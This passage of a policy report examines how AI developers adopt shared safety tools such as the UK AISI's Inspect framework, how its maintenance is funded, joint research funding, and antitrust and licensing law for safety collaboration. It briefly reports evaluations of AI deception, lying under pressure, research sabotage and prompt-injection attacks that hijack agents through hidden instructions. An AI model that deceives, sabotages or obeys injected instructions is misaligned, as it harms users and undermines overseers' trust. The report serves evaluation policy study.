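- Run: the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
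- Scale: the means to host the largest open-weight models.

An organisation can adopt one layer of the design or copy all of it, which AISI describes as building "their own AISI". A new national institute could save a lot of work this way. A company that already serves a model to millions of people has presumably solved most of the problems the design addresses.

Government funding alone does not explain why people choose a tool. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has its own free test software, Dioptra, which it designed mainly to measure how well machine-learning models withstand attacks. But when CAISI wanted to run CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, it started from the code in Inspect Evals, according to an AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact. CAISI may well use Dioptra for other purposes. It probably chose Inspect here because Inspect was made for language models that use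 tools, and someone had already implemented CyBench in it.

### What developers' own documents show

AISI's announcement names no leading developer among Inspect's users. It mentions more than 240 contributors to the core code but doesn't list their employers, and an engineer who contributes a fix does not commit a company to using the software. Inspect Evals also contains tests labelled GDM, the usual abbreviation for Google DeepMind, but a developer can supply a test to the collection without running Inspect.

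xAI provides direct evidence. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company states that it ran CyBench in Inspect. Its later model cards are less specific:

| Model | Date of card | CyBench score | Software named for cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Inspect |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 39% | None |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 53% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not reported | Grok Build |

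The model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 list Grok 4's score beside the new model's, so xAI may have kept the same set-up. That would be routine use, but the documents show only a single use in 2025, which counts as a trial.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes closer to use in a release decision. xAI reasoned that the model's CyBench score did not exceed what other leading models could do, and concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. However, the card does not name a score that would have changed xAI's plans, and it does not mention Inspect.

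xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) no longer includes CyBench. xAI used other hacking tests and ran them in Grok Build, its own coding agent. A plausible reason for using Grok Build is that developers want to know what their models can do in the software customers will use. Inspect's support for outside agents is meant to meet this need, but testing in the developer's own software meets it automatically.

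Anthropic uses Inspect less directly, but probably more regularly, through Petri, an open-source tool it released in October 2025. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. Petri tests models for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic states that it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

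This is routine use of Petri, and therefore of Inspect for as long as Petri has run on it. Anthropic has since made major changes to Petri's architecture, and its announcement doesn't say whether Petri still runs on Inspect. The announcement also doesn't show that a bad Petri result has ever delayed a Claude model, so the evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic has used Petri in a release decision.

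xAI audited Grok 4.20 with an internal tool it had built from Petri 2.0, but reported no such audit in the card for Grok 4.6. The Decoder mentions that Petri was also part of a collaboration with OpenAI, but doesn't explain which company ran it. AISI itself made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Code that the British government paid for thus seems to have reached one developer, and then both a rival and the government itself through that developer's tool.

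Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see its results as neutral. This suggests that who owns a tool affects whether developers adopt it. A company may hesitate to depend on a competitor's test, even when the code is free, and ownership by a government or nonprofit can remove that objection.

Smaller developers and research teams use Inspect openly. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper by the developers of a small model for military tasks, reports running every evaluation in Inspect and taking its general-purpose tests from Inspect Evals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used Inspect for agent tests but OpenCompass, another open-source framework, as its main platform. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (July 2026) still described Inspect as "not yet a universal standard in the field".

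Whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta run Inspect is a matter for their own system cards and code repositories to settle.

### Comparable results and free choices

If two developers run the same dataset with the same solver and scorer, readers can compare their scores. Inspect makes this easier, but it lets users change each part. The EdgeRunner developers recorded the exact versions of Inspect and the Inspect Evals code they used, so another team could repeat the set-up. This matters because the software changes quickly. They used version 0.3.130 of Inspect, from September 2025, and by May 2026 it had reached version 0.3.224, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026).

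xAI's results on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, show how much a scorer can matter. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4, 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode and 27% for Grok 4.20. The figure for Grok 4.6 is 1.9%, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The change may be an improvement. It also makes it impossible to tell from the cards how much more honest the model became. With transcripts from the earlier tests, anyone could apply the new grading rule to the older models and find out.

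A shared framework also lets each developer choose which tests to report. xAI tested Grok 4.6's safeguards against hacking requests with HackerBench, an internal test set. Outsiders can read the score but cannot run the test on another company's model.

A framework also does not determine what a developer must do after a bad result. AgentDojo, a public test, measures how often an attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. In its model cards, xAI reported that these attacks succeeded 5% of the time against Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode and 33% against Grok 4.20. The test settings may have differed, so the increase is uncertain. xAI published the higher figure and released the model, as it was free to do. Inspect has no pass mark for releasing a model, and AISI cannot impose one by improving the software.

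### Who keeps the software working

Inspect's open-source licence lets people keep using and changing the code even if AISI stops paying for it. But test software soon breaks without maintenance, because it depends on other software that keeps changing. Many of the tests load data with tools from the company Hugging Face, and when it released version 4.0.0 of one of its packages, some of the evaluations in Inspect Evals stopped working. Other updates can be worse, because they change how a test behaves without anyone noticing.

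Public money for Inspect Evals ran short in late 2025, while its number of users was growing. Arcadia Impact, which had maintained the collection under contract to AISI since January 2025, asked AISI to pay for three full-time posts instead of 1.5. AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover VAT, a sales tax, so Arcadia got 1.2 posts and £53,000 for September to November.

Arcadia had promised contributors a first response within three days. It calculated that it would have less than two-thirds of the engineering time needed to meet that deadline in at least 80% of cases. It therefore asked private donors for $50,000 and warned that reviews and repairs would nearly stop without the money. Arcadia had every reason to stress the danger because it was raising funds, but the donors were persuaded and gave the full amount. Two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over.

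With the donations, Arcadia expected to have £90,000 for the three months, enough for about three posts. At that rate, a year would cost roughly £360,000. Any of the leading developers could easily pay this, but each has reason to wait for another to do so.

The arrangements changed on 8 May 2026. Since then, anyone who writes a new evaluation has kept the code in their own repository, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register. By September, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining the collection and accepting code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Others can report a fault and upload their logs as evidence. This limits the central team's work but leaves each author responsible for maintaining their own test, and researchers gain little from maintaining a paper's code for years after publication.

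Parts of the wider system depend on individuals. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, one programmer described a month of full-time work on Inspect and asked for another $10,000 to continue for the next month. Meridian Labs had based two of its add-on packages on his code.

Slow repairs matter more to a developer than to most users. A company a week from a release cannot wait long for a volunteer to fix a test, but it can tell its own engineers to fix an in-house tool overnight. Uncertain maintenance therefore raises *c*, even though the software is free. A developer could protect itself by maintaining its own private copy of Inspect. If several did so, their copies would increasingly differ, making their scores harder to compare.

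## How rivals fund and steer research together, and what competition law allows

Any of the leading developers could have paid to maintain Inspect Evals, but each had a reason to let another pay. Joint funding is one way around this. AISI's Alignment Project is a public fund that also takes company money. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up in 2024, relied on companies joining as members. Developers will help equip the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026. Sematech, the American semiconductor consortium, is older than all of these, and economists have measured its effect on its members.

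| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the work | Who does it | How results reach developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | AISI, with outside reviewers | 60 outside research teams | Developers must pick up the findings themselves |
| NIST consortium | NIST pays its own staff; members give time and expertise | NIST | Working groups of members and officials | Through members' own participants and NIST guidance |
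| AI Biosecurity Lab | The UK government in cash; OpenAI and Anthropic in kind | The lab, an independent nonprofit | Lab staff, with public bodies and company scientists | Through research collaborations |
| Sematech | The US government and member companies, about half each | Mainly the members | Permanent staff and engineers on loan | Engineers return to their employers |

### A public fund with company money

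The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added that month. The UK institute does not say how much Anthropic or Microsoft gave.

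AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then worked with those applicants on their budgets, their plans and their account of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants, which was fewer than one in 13 of all applicants but well over half of the shortlist. AISI therefore had most of its influence before that review, when it cut the list and helped applicants reshape their ideas.

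Most of the winning projects are far from producing anything a developer could install. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which solution today's optimisers will settle on, but the Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let a developer steer training towards safer outcomes. To use it, a developer would have to change how it trains its next model, which is a far bigger step than running a test in Inspect. The team will also check whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training. If it does, developers will have a commercial reason to try the method.

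Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. A third grant pays economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, to study rules and incentives for AI systems, such as what a system should remember or forget.

The Alignment Project says it offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. Its first grants date from February 2026, and a second round was due to open that summer. Its home page names no second-round grants and no developer that has used a funded result. Because the first grants are so recent, the lack of a known user is only weak evidence about the quality of the research. The fund has attracted money and applicants, but it has not yet provided evidence that any developer has adopted or even tried the research.

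In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explains the company's £5.6 million contribution to the fund by saying that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". If this is OpenAI's reason, it values the fund because outsiders do the work, and pushing grant holders towards its own assumptions would defeat the purpose. But a press release is weak evidence of motive, and the contribution also buys goodwill with a government that tests OpenAI's models.

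### A consortium with more than 200 members

NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities and civil society groups. Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this type of contract, a US federal laboratory can share staff and facilities with an outside partner but cannot pay it. Working groups covered subjects such as red-teaming and testing for dangerous capabilities.

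A group of this size can give NIST a wide range of comments on draft guidance, but it is a poor place to discuss anything confidential. An engineer is unlikely to describe an unreleased model's weaknesses in front of 200 organisations, several of them direct competitors.

The consortium's aims then changed with the government. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Three months later the Commerce Department turned the institute that ran the consortium into CAISI. CAISI now seems to deal with the leading developers mainly by testing their models directly. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary by aicentral, puts the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, many of them done before the model's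 release. Direct testing lets a developer show CAISI an unreleased model without showing it to rivals.

### A laboratory that runs on credits

The UK government will put £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together add up to £200 million, none of it in cash. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models through a biodefence programme. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may offer access to its models.

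On paper, the companies are therefore providing up to two-thirds of the total. But credits that customers would buy for £100 million probably cost the developer less to supply, particularly if it has spare computing power. The lab also can't use OpenAI's credits to hire a virologist or test another company's model. In-kind support on this scale is becoming common. Earlier in October, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in the UK.

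The lab will begin by looking for ways to detect new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Health agencies and drug companies will be the natural users of these results. The developers are suppliers, and contributing money does not make them users. They could apply the lab's findings to their own models only if it also found out, for instance, which biological abilities are dangerous enough to need a safeguard. The lab's remit could cover this, because it includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

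The announcement did not include a director, site, start date or timetable for spending the £100 million. The lab will be independent, like a charity or research institute, and the government wants philanthropists to contribute as well.

### What Sematech did to its members' research

Fourteen American chip companies founded Sematech with the Defense Department in 1987, when Japanese manufacturers were taking their customers. The federal government paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Members paid the rest in proportion to their sales. More than half of the technical staff were engineers on loan, who later took what they had learned back to their employers.

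Sematech first planned to develop manufacturing processes that all its members could use. This proved difficult because members competed partly on how they made their chips and were reluctant to share their methods. The consortium turned instead to helping equipment makers improve the machines that every member bought. The companies thus found the boundary of pre-competitive research only after they had started work. AI safety probably has a similar boundary, with developers willing to share test software and secure sandboxes but not training techniques.

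In *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Total spending should have risen if Sematech mainly committed members to research they would otherwise have skipped, and fallen if it mainly kept them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and found that Sematech had reduced members' research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year.

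That supports the second explanation. But companies that save money through joint research also have a reason to pay for it themselves, and Sematech's members continued to do so after federal funding ended in 1996. The government subsidy may have helped rivals start working together, but it was apparently not needed to keep them together.

The estimate uses non-members to judge what members would have spent anyway, but the comparison may not be fair because companies chose whether to join. It also covers research that made members' products cheaper or better. For AI safety, a 9% fall in spending could be good or bad. If five developers each spend £2 million on similar sandboxes, replacing them with a shared one that costs £3 million would save £7 million with no loss of safety. But if a developer shrinks its own safety team because the public programme exists, spending also falls and important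 work stops. A funder would need to know which projects the companies had dropped, and cannot learn that from spending totals.

### Company influence and company use

Sematech's history partly supports the fear that company money will steer public research towards questions that suit the companies, since its members did change the agenda. They changed it to something they could use, which was probably better for the public programme than a manufacturing process that nobody adopted. The members' interests were also close to the government's, because both wanted a stronger American chip industry. A developer and a safety institute can disagree about much more, since the developer may prefer research that improves its product to research that could delay it.

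AISI runs the selection for the Alignment Project, and the advisory board that guides the fund's research focus reserves no seats for companies. Some advisers do have ties to companies or grant holders. One is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organization, LawZero, won one of the first grants. He may have had no part in that decision, because reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that any adviser acted improperly. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field with few senior experts. However, AISI's announcement does not explain how the fund handles conflicts of interest, and publishing a rule would take almost no effort.

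Similar ties exist around the laboratory. Matt Clifford, who welcomed it on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

An industry-run fund gives companies more control. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund that pays independent researchers. The fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists. Its grant holders ultimately depend on the companies whose models they study, whereas in the Alignment Project a public body stands between companies and researchers.

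The case for involving developers is strongest when their staff do some of the research. An engineer who has spent a year on a shared method can install it cheaply at their own company, which lowers *c*, the developer's spending on adoption. Funding the research does not have this effect on its own. The Alignment Project is well protected against steering by developers, but it does little to help them adopt its results, because the mentors it provides to grant holders come from AISI. Developers could lend engineers to individual projects without getting a vote on who receives a grant. They could also tell AISI in advance what evidence they would need before trying a method.

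The NIST consortium is a reminder that a government can steer research too. The change that Wired reported came from the public partner.

### When the money stops

A method that many companies rely on can still lose its funding suddenly. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security teams know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list under a federal contract. On 15 April 2025, it warned the list's board that the contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

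The list was far more widely used than any shared AI safety method has been, but its budget was still not secure. Companies had built it into their own software and routines, so a lapse in funding would have done more damage. In response, board members announced a foundation to end the list's dependence on a single government.

A developer considering a shared method has to allow for the same risk. The Alignment Project is better placed than the CVE list in one respect, because it has more than a dozen backers. But its grants pay for new research, so someone else will have to maintain the results. At the Biosecurity Lab, credits from two companies are a large part of the support, so if either withdrew, the lab could lose much of its computing power. Multi-year contracts with long notice periods would reduce these risks more than a larger sum for one year.

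### How competition law treats a joint project

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits companies from agreeing not to compete in ways that harm customers. Most leading developers are American, so US law matters most. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains how it applies to AI safety in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

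Courts judge agreements between rivals in two main ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are normally illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at each agreement's purpose and effects to decide whether its benefits for competition outweigh the damage.

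If two developers pool ten engineers to build a test of models' hacking skills, they avoid paying twice for the same work and probably get a better test, but they might compete less hard on the quality of their own testing. Under the rule of reason, a court could consider both effects, and the developers would have a good chance of winning. If they agreed on a minimum price for models that passed the test, however, a court would not consider the argument that the extra revenue paid for safety.

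Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides by itself to use Inspect, or to delay a model, has not agreed to anything with a rival. This gives a public fund a legal advantage over a consortium. Each company can pay AISI separately, AISI picks the projects, and each company decides alone whether to use the results. A consortium needs more care because rivals meet directly.

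| What rivals might do together | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|
| Design evaluations or test each other's models | Rule of reason |
| Share reports of incidents, weaknesses and defences | Rule of reason, if the exchange leaves out commercial plans |
| Exchange release dates or future prices | High risk, because it can help them collude |
| Agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers | Illegal *per se* |
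| Promise to stop development when a model fails a test | High risk of being illegal *per se* |

Rivals usually run less antitrust risk when they share technical information than when they share commercial information. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, lawyers advise companies to define a joint project narrowly, keep commercial information out of it and continue to make their own decisions. Commercial information is hard to keep out when the project involves an unreleased model, because a visiting engineer who tests the model may be able to guess when it will come out and what it will do. A government institute could avoid this problem by testing both companies' models and giving each company only its own results.

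Open membership also matters because, as aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. A threshold that only the richest companies can afford to test against would keep others out of the market, even if nobody intended that. Publishing the test and letting any developer run it makes a complaint about exclusion much weaker.

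### The law on joint research

Congress has tried to reduce the legal risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 grew out of a 1984 law whose supporters said that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The 1993 act guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the damage, but only the actual damage if the partners have notified the authorities of their venture. Partners that win may be able to recover their legal fees.

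The Act defines joint ventures broadly, to include experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, prototypes and the exchange of research data. Felstead concludes that rivals could probably design red-teaming procedures together, or exchange technical benchmarks, under its protection. However, the protection applies only to people who make or perform a contract, so researchers who swap results informally may not be covered. Developers that want the protection should put their arrangement in a written contract, which can also settle how they divide patents and other rights.

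The Act does not protect members of a joint venture when they exchange information about costs, sales or prices that the research does not reasonably require, or when they agree to divide a market or restrict how a partner supplies its products. A venture could therefore build an evaluation under the Act, but the Act would not protect its members if they also agreed to withhold any model that failed.

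A safety purpose does not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits, such as safety, against lost competition. Rivals would therefore be wise to explain how a joint project improves products or research, rather than rely on the claim that it makes AI safer.

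### Agreements to slow down

The hardest legal cases are agreements to pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It tells its rivals, and they stop similar work until adequate precautions are in place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* goes through four legal forms the scheme could take:

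- Each developer pauses by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure. There is little legal risk, since nobody has agreed to anything.
- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could well treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it *per se*.
- Every developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failed test would still limit another's output. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
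- The law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The argument for the auditor relies on cases in which rivals must cooperate for a product to exist at all. College football teams, for example, must agree on rules before they can play a game. The comparison is rather strained, because developers have sold AI models for years without such an agreement.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other company would presumably have to accept the help, and a court might see that as an agreement between the two.

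On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to slow down until safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that coordinated commitments of this kind could count as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the 1993 Act protects them only in part. On 18 September, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow its development. No court has yet ruled on whether the companies made an agreement.

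For shared safety methods, the legal risk therefore rises with the level of uptake. Rivals take little legal risk by building a test together and promising to run it, but they take more if they promise one another to act on the result. Yet that second promise is the one that would reduce *d*, the business a developer loses to a rival that does not hold back. A developer can still state its own rule for acting on the result in its safety framework, as long as it decides alone.

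### Guidance since December 2024

From 2000 to 2024, developers could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued. The guidelines contained "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered rivals whose combined market share was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. Neither would have helped the leading AI developers much, because a safety project that most of them joined would soon be too large to qualify.

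The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They considered the guidelines unreliable, partly because the text did not cover AI, pricing algorithms or data sharing, according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the FTC, later said the decision was made "out of spite and resentment". In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including information sharing. They had not issued a replacement when aicentral wrote about the matter after the comment period ended.

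A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched this service on 8 July 2026 and invited companies to apply. On 5 August it withdrew a letter it had sent to a company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such a letter can be useful for decades, but a developer can't treat it as permanent.

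Officials have been fairly welcoming to joint safety work but hostile to an exemption from antitrust law. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but was watching for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that the department might update a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of attacks and defences. Woodward also offered to meet any developer with a concern. None had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

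Oddly, companies that complained of legal uncertainty had not taken up the simplest way to reduce it. They had also cooperated without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and OpenAI's head of global policy said in September 2026 that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 exercise left out unreleased models, but trade secrets could explain it equally well. The claim that antitrust law is discouraging safety research rests largely on statements by developers, who would benefit from looser rules.

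### Proposals for reform

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies objected that it could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The companies apparently made a broader request in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson, who called the bid "moat-digging", suspects the companies of using regulation to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, sees no need for an exemption because the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

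Felstead's least permissive proposal is new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for joint safety research. A more permissive one would copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would similarly protect exchanges of information and assistance concerning the risks of the most advanced models, while letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The most permissive proposal would amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses, provided they have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that others could review.

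Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 rejected an exemption from competition law, and many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep their models safe. The Chamber represents businesses and chose its own contributors, so their answers are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession.

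Guidance would probably be enough for the joint research in this section. The law already favours such research, and a clear statement from the agencies would mainly save developers time and legal fees. An agreement to pause would need more, because guidance binds only the agency that issues it. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and the subscribers who sued in September could do so without the Justice Department's permission. Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but the Accord gives them no antitrust immunity. Only Congress can create a new exemption from the Sherman Act.

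## Licences, patents and contract terms

Even when a developer can lawfully work with its rivals, it still needs permission to use what the work produces. Copyright covers code, test questions and written procedures, and it normally belongs to the people who wrote them or to their employer. A patent covers an invention, and its owner can stop a company from using it even if the company wrote all its own code. Contracts add further limits, because anyone who opens an account with a model's developer agrees to its terms. Using a method can therefore comply with copyright and still infringe a patent or break a contract.

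### From a grant to a rival's training run

One of the first projects the Alignment Project funded was research at Stanford on optimisers. Suppose it succeeds, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to train models with the new optimiser.

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a grant recipient such as Stanford would own the intellectual property it develops, while the fund would get a permanent, royalty-free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Under the licence in DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the contract for projects that the UK's science department pays for itself, the department may copy, publish and sub-license the results, or sell products that contain them, "for the purpose of supporting other projects".

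If Stanford patented the optimiser and promised it to Anthropic alone, Google DeepMind could ask the department for a sub-licence but might not get one. The contract defines "use" broadly enough to include products for anyone in the world, but training a commercial model may not count as supporting another project. A cautious lawyer would want the department's view in writing. The department's licence also covers only what Stanford produced during the funding period. If the optimiser depended on an older Stanford patent, the department would have no right to sub-license that patent.

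Other members of the coalition may use different agreements, and the funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, for-profit applicants face additional terms and may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company. A start-up with investors to repay has more reason than a university to sell its method, perhaps to a single developer at a high price.

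AISI's earlier *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), worth up to £200,000 each, had simpler terms. Recipients also owned their results, but they had to make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public and, unless they agreed otherwise in writing, release any software under an open-source licence. A rival could then use the software without asking the university or the government.

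The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government funder that also backs the Alignment Project. Under its standard grant agreement (ARIA, 2024), recipients own their results and should try to make money from them. They must normally give ARIA 30 days' notice before publishing, so that the agency can raise the possibility of a patent. If they license the results commercially to a company outside the UK, they must charge an extra 25% and pay it to ARIA. An American developer would pay £125 for a licence that cost a British developer £100.

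The surcharge is a percentage of the price, so a free release would avoid it. ARIA's terms also limit universities to either 10% of the shares in a company formed to sell the results or a capped royalty. These rules make sense for a new sensor or drug that one company will bring to market, but less sense for a safety method that the public wants every competitor to use.

ARIA was more flexible in one part of Safeguarded AI, its programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) planned to let applicants propose their own intellectual property rules, instead of setting any itself, for the main phase of the machine-learning work, which was to take place in a secure environment. Applicants would also have to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders, who might well want a say in who could use the results.

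### Ownership under American law

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. They must report each invention to the agency that funded it, and the government gets a free licence to use it for its own purposes. This licence is narrower than the British department's, because the government generally can't let a company use the invention for the company's own business.

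Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an American university may grant one developer an exclusive licence to a federally funded invention. The agency that funded the work can force the university to license others in a few circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, but no agency used this "march-in" power in the Act's first 40 years. Supporters of the Act argue that a company won't spend years turning an invention into a product if rivals can copy the result. That is a good argument for a drug that needs expensive trials, but most evaluations need far less money to finish, and an evaluation that only one developer can run cannot help anyone compare models.

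The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions, but most evaluation software is distributed under copyright licences. Training or watermarking techniques are more likely than test questions to raise patent issues.

Companies that work directly with NIST sign cooperative research and development agreements, as did members of its AI consortium. Federal law lets the laboratory and its partner agree in advance who will own any inventions. If a federal employee helps make one, the laboratory must give the partner the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field, and the government keeps a licence for itself. The parties may also keep some results confidential for up to five years.

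An exclusive option may persuade a single company to contribute staff and equipment. But in a consortium of 200 members, it would be hard to administer and would defeat much of the consortium's purpose. NIST does better to publish its own work on shared safety methods freely. This is easy because text and code that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright protection in the United States.

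### Licences for software and data

AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence, which is only a few paragraphs long. Users can copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. They don't have to publish their changes or tell AISI that they use it. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024), an article for the industry group OpenUK, explains that AISI chose open source to build trust and encourage participation.

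Licences like this are called permissive, and a developer's lawyers can usually approve one in minutes. That lowers *c*, the cost of adoption. But users don't have to report their use to AISI, which makes uptake harder to measure.

Apache 2.0 is also permissive but deals with patents explicitly. Each contributor grants users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would infringe. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company adds a sandbox to a shared framework, and the company holds a patent on that kind of sandbox. Under Apache 2.0, the company can't later charge the framework's users for the patent. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so users would have to argue that permission was implied. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent also loses the patent licences that came with it.

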